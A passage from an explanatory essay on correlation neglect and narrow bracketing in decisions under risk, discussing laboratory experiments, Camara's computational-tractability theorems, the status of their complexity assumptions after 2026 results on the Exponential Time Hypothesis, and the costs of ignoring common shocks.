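| 1,000 | 12.5 | 11.4 |
| 10,000 | 1,250 | 664 |

(The formula overstates the last error because it keeps γ fixed, while a person who wins 10,000 or 20,000 becomes less averse to risk.)

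An error of 0.125 on two matched bets of 100 is too small to matter much. But ten such bets contain 45 pairs, each with the same error, so the total error is about 5.6. Small bets are therefore harmless only if the total amount riding on the same event is also small.

Some laboratory mistakes are excusable because the stakes are small. Those in Eyster and Weizsäcker's main problems, for example, cost a typical student about five cents.

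The same excuse fails for Baltussen and Post's students. If the stakes are too small for covariance to matter, they are also too small for variance to matter, and the students should have put everything in lottery B1, which had the highest average payoff at 33.3 euros. A student with 10,000 euros in savings would need only about 13 cents to make up for its risk. Instead, most of them accepted a lower average payoff to reduce risk, but they ignored covariance when spreading their money across lotteries and ended up with a dominated portfolio.

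The quartering rule also requires the package to be a simple sum. When correlation changes the average payoff, the error is proportional to the stakes, so halving the stakes only halves the error. In the experiment by Rees-Jones and colleagues, a participant who overlooked the common test score could lose $1 of an average $6.25, and would lose the same 16 per cent if every prize were a thousand times larger. The buyer who neglects correlation likewise overpays by 10 per cent for the senior claim on two half-shares of one bond, whatever the size of the purchase.

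### The cost of working it out

Suppose a person faces 100 decisions with two options each. The full list has only 200 options, but there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to combine them. Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, asks how anyone could choose well in such situations, assuming the person can use any method that a computer could carry out. Camara calls choices tractable if some algorithm produces them in time that grows no faster than a power of the list's length, and rational if they maximise expected utility for some continuous utility function, which need not be the person's true one.

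Camara's first theorem concerns choices in which the sources of payoff are interchangeable, such as income from different assets. If these choices are rational and can be computed in a reasonable time, they look exactly like narrow bracketing, or deciding on each gamble separately. The person's apparent utility is then a sum of separate utilities, one for each source. For someone who cares only about total income, this means risk neutrality, so an investor who is averse to risk over total income can't maximise expected utility in every situation in a reasonable time.

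The proof turns MAX 2-SAT, a known hard problem, into a choice between gambles. The problem is to set variables to true or false so that as many conditions as possible are satisfied. Suppose the variables are a and b, and the conditions are "a or b", "not a, or b" and "a, or not b". Each condition becomes an equally likely state, and a person chooses one gamble for each variable. The gamble "a is true" pays in states 1 and 3, and "a is false" pays in state 2. The gamble "b is true" pays in states 1 and 2, and "b is false" pays in state 3. A person who wants at least one payment, and gets nothing extra from a second, should choose "true" both times, which covers all three states. With hundreds of conditions and variables, anyone who could always choose the best gambles could also solve MAX 2-SAT. Camara extends the construction to every utility function that treats the sources alike and isn't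 a simple sum.

Correlation causes the difficulty, because the person has to track which gambles pay in the same states. But the theorem supports narrow bracketing more than correlation neglect in the strict sense. When the states are listed, assuming independence makes a package harder to evaluate. With two assets and four states, there are four true totals, but someone who treats the assets as independent has to consider sixteen. Neglect saves work only if the person summarises each asset by its mean and variance, which avoids looking up thousands of covariances.

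### Doing better by looking inconsistent

Camara's fourth theorem concerns what a person with limited time should do. Suppose there are 100 equally likely states and 98 decisions, and the person has square-root utility and no other wealth. Each decision has a solo bet, which pays 100 in one state unique to that decision, and a shared bet, which pays 100 in states 99 and 100.

A narrow bracketer takes the shared bet every time because it is twice as likely to pay out as a solo bet, and so does someone who neglects correlation. They receive 9,800 with a 2 per cent chance and otherwise nothing, which is worth as much to them as a certain 3.9. A person who takes one shared bet and 97 solo bets receives 100 in 99 states out of 100, which is worth as much as a certain 98. The bracketer's expected utility is a fifth of what was possible. Camara proves that this fraction falls towards zero as the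 number of decisions grows, and that the same is true of any tractable method whose choices fit a continuous utility function.

A simple greedy rule avoids this. The person takes the decisions in order and picks whatever adds the most expected utility to the bets already chosen, without thinking about later decisions. In the example, they take the shared bet first and then solo bets, which is the best possible choice. For utility functions like the square root, Camara proves that the greedy rule always secures at least half of the best expected utility. An outside observer would call the rule irrational because it gives earlier decisions absolute priority over later ones, which no continuous utility function can explain. The person can do better still by working out both the bracketed and the greedy choice and taking the better one.

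The greedy rule works because the person checks how each new bet relates to the ones they already hold, so its success does not justify correlation neglect.

### Which of the theorems still stand

Like most results about hard problems, Camara's rest on unproved assumptions. All three concern 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, each of the form "at least one of these three statements is true", can all hold at once. The strongest is a version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to which no algorithm can solve 3-SAT in less than exponential time. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the hypothesis is false, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity.

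| Camara's result | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1: with interchangeable sources, rational and tractable choice is narrow bracketing | P ≠ NP | Assumption still open |
| Theorem 2: in general, such choice allows only limited links between decisions | Exponential Time Hypothesis, in a version that allows the algorithm extra help | Assumption false |
| Theorem 3: with links that limited, the best choice is tractable | None | Stands |
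| Theorem 4: no rational and tractable method guarantees a fixed fraction of the best result | NP ⊄ P/poly, a stronger form of P ≠ NP | Assumption still open, but the proof borrows from Theorem 2 |

Camara's version of the hypothesis allows the algorithm some precomputed advice that depends only on the size of the problem. That version also fails, because the algorithm in Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) is deterministic and needs no advice.

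Theorem 2 covers choices such as where to live and what to buy there. A person might decide on snow boots and petrol separately, but only after choosing a city. Camara calls this dynamic bracketing. According to the theorem, the largest cluster of decisions that all affect one another can grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions. The proof of that limit no longer holds, though Fortnow points out that a result derived from the hypothesis may still be true. Assuming only NP ⊄ P/poly, Camara also proves a looser limit, that the cluster can't grow as fast as any fixed power of the number of decisions. That proof still holds, and the looser limit seems to be enough for Theorem 4, although the guaranteed fraction may then fall to zero more slowly. The guarantee for the greedy rule doesn't depend on any of these assumptions.

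The claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) has no practical effect on how hard it is to choose. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables or clauses, far more than any computer could store.

### Small problems in the laboratory

Camara's theorems describe how the work of choosing grows with the number of decisions. They place no limits on any single problem because, as Camara notes, an algorithm can memorise the best answer to any finite set of menus. Eyster and Weizsäcker's problems had 61 ways to divide 60 points between two assets, and a student could work out the payoffs of any division with four additions. Tversky and Kahneman's pair of decisions had four combinations. Yet across the versions of their experiment, Ellis and Freeman classify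 between 68 and 78 per cent of subjects as narrow bracketers, even though the tasks had only one or two parts.

A milder version of the defence is more plausible. People may bracket everywhere because they face thousands of decisions, and checking which ones are small enough to solve properly would itself take effort. Musolff and Zimmermann's finding that people ignore more when they have to calculate fits this. But Enke and Zimmermann removed most double-counting by drawing attention to the overlap, without making the arithmetic easier. This suggests that people often fail to notice the problem, which the effort of calculating can't explain.

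### Where neglect costs most

Neglect is expensive when a large part of someone's wealth depends on one event. Suppose a worker will earn 40,000 if their firm does well and 20,000 if it does badly, with equal chances, and owns shares in the firm that will be worth 40,000 or nothing. They end up with 80,000 or 20,000. With square-root utility, this is worth the same to them as a sure 45,000, which is 5,000 less than the average. If they treat their wages and shares as independent, they value the total at about 47,200 and so notice little more than half of that 5,000 loss. Selling the shares for a sure 18,000 would leave them with 58,000 or 38,000, which is worth about 47,500. They would value the sale correctly, because it leaves only one risk, but would think they gained almost nothing from it.

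Common shocks are costly even when the correlations are weak, as long as there are many gambles. If n gambles have the same variance σ² and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance of an equal split is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Someone who neglects correlation thinks the average of n gambles, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/n. With 100 gambles and a correlation of 0.1, the true variance is 0.109σ², not 0.01σ², so the standard deviation is 3.3 times as large as they think. Adding more gambles increases this ratio, because the perceived variance keeps falling while the true variance never drops below 0.1σ². An investor who borrows until perceived risk reaches some limit would borrow far too much.

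An investor who distrusts 4,950 separate correlations can replace them with one rough figure for how strongly everything depends on the economy, so noisy estimates don't justify assuming independence here. In Chen's simulations, pulling the estimates towards a model with a single common factor did better than using the raw estimates in every case. The simulated returns came from such a model, which favours this method, but real shares also tend to rise and fall with the market.

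The largest relative errors arise when a payoff depends on several things failing together, as with a senior claim on a pool of loans, or a backup that matters only when the main plan fails. If two things each fail with chance p, the chance that both fail is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two bets each have a 10 per cent chance of failing, a correlation of 0.1 between the failures raises the chance that both fail from 1 per cent to 1.9 per cent. If each has a 1 per cent chance of failing, the same correlation raises the chance that both fail from 0.01 per cent to about 0.11 per cent, eleven times as high. An investor dividing money between two shares could safely ignore a correlation that could ruin an insurer who ignored it when pricing a policy that pays only if both fail.
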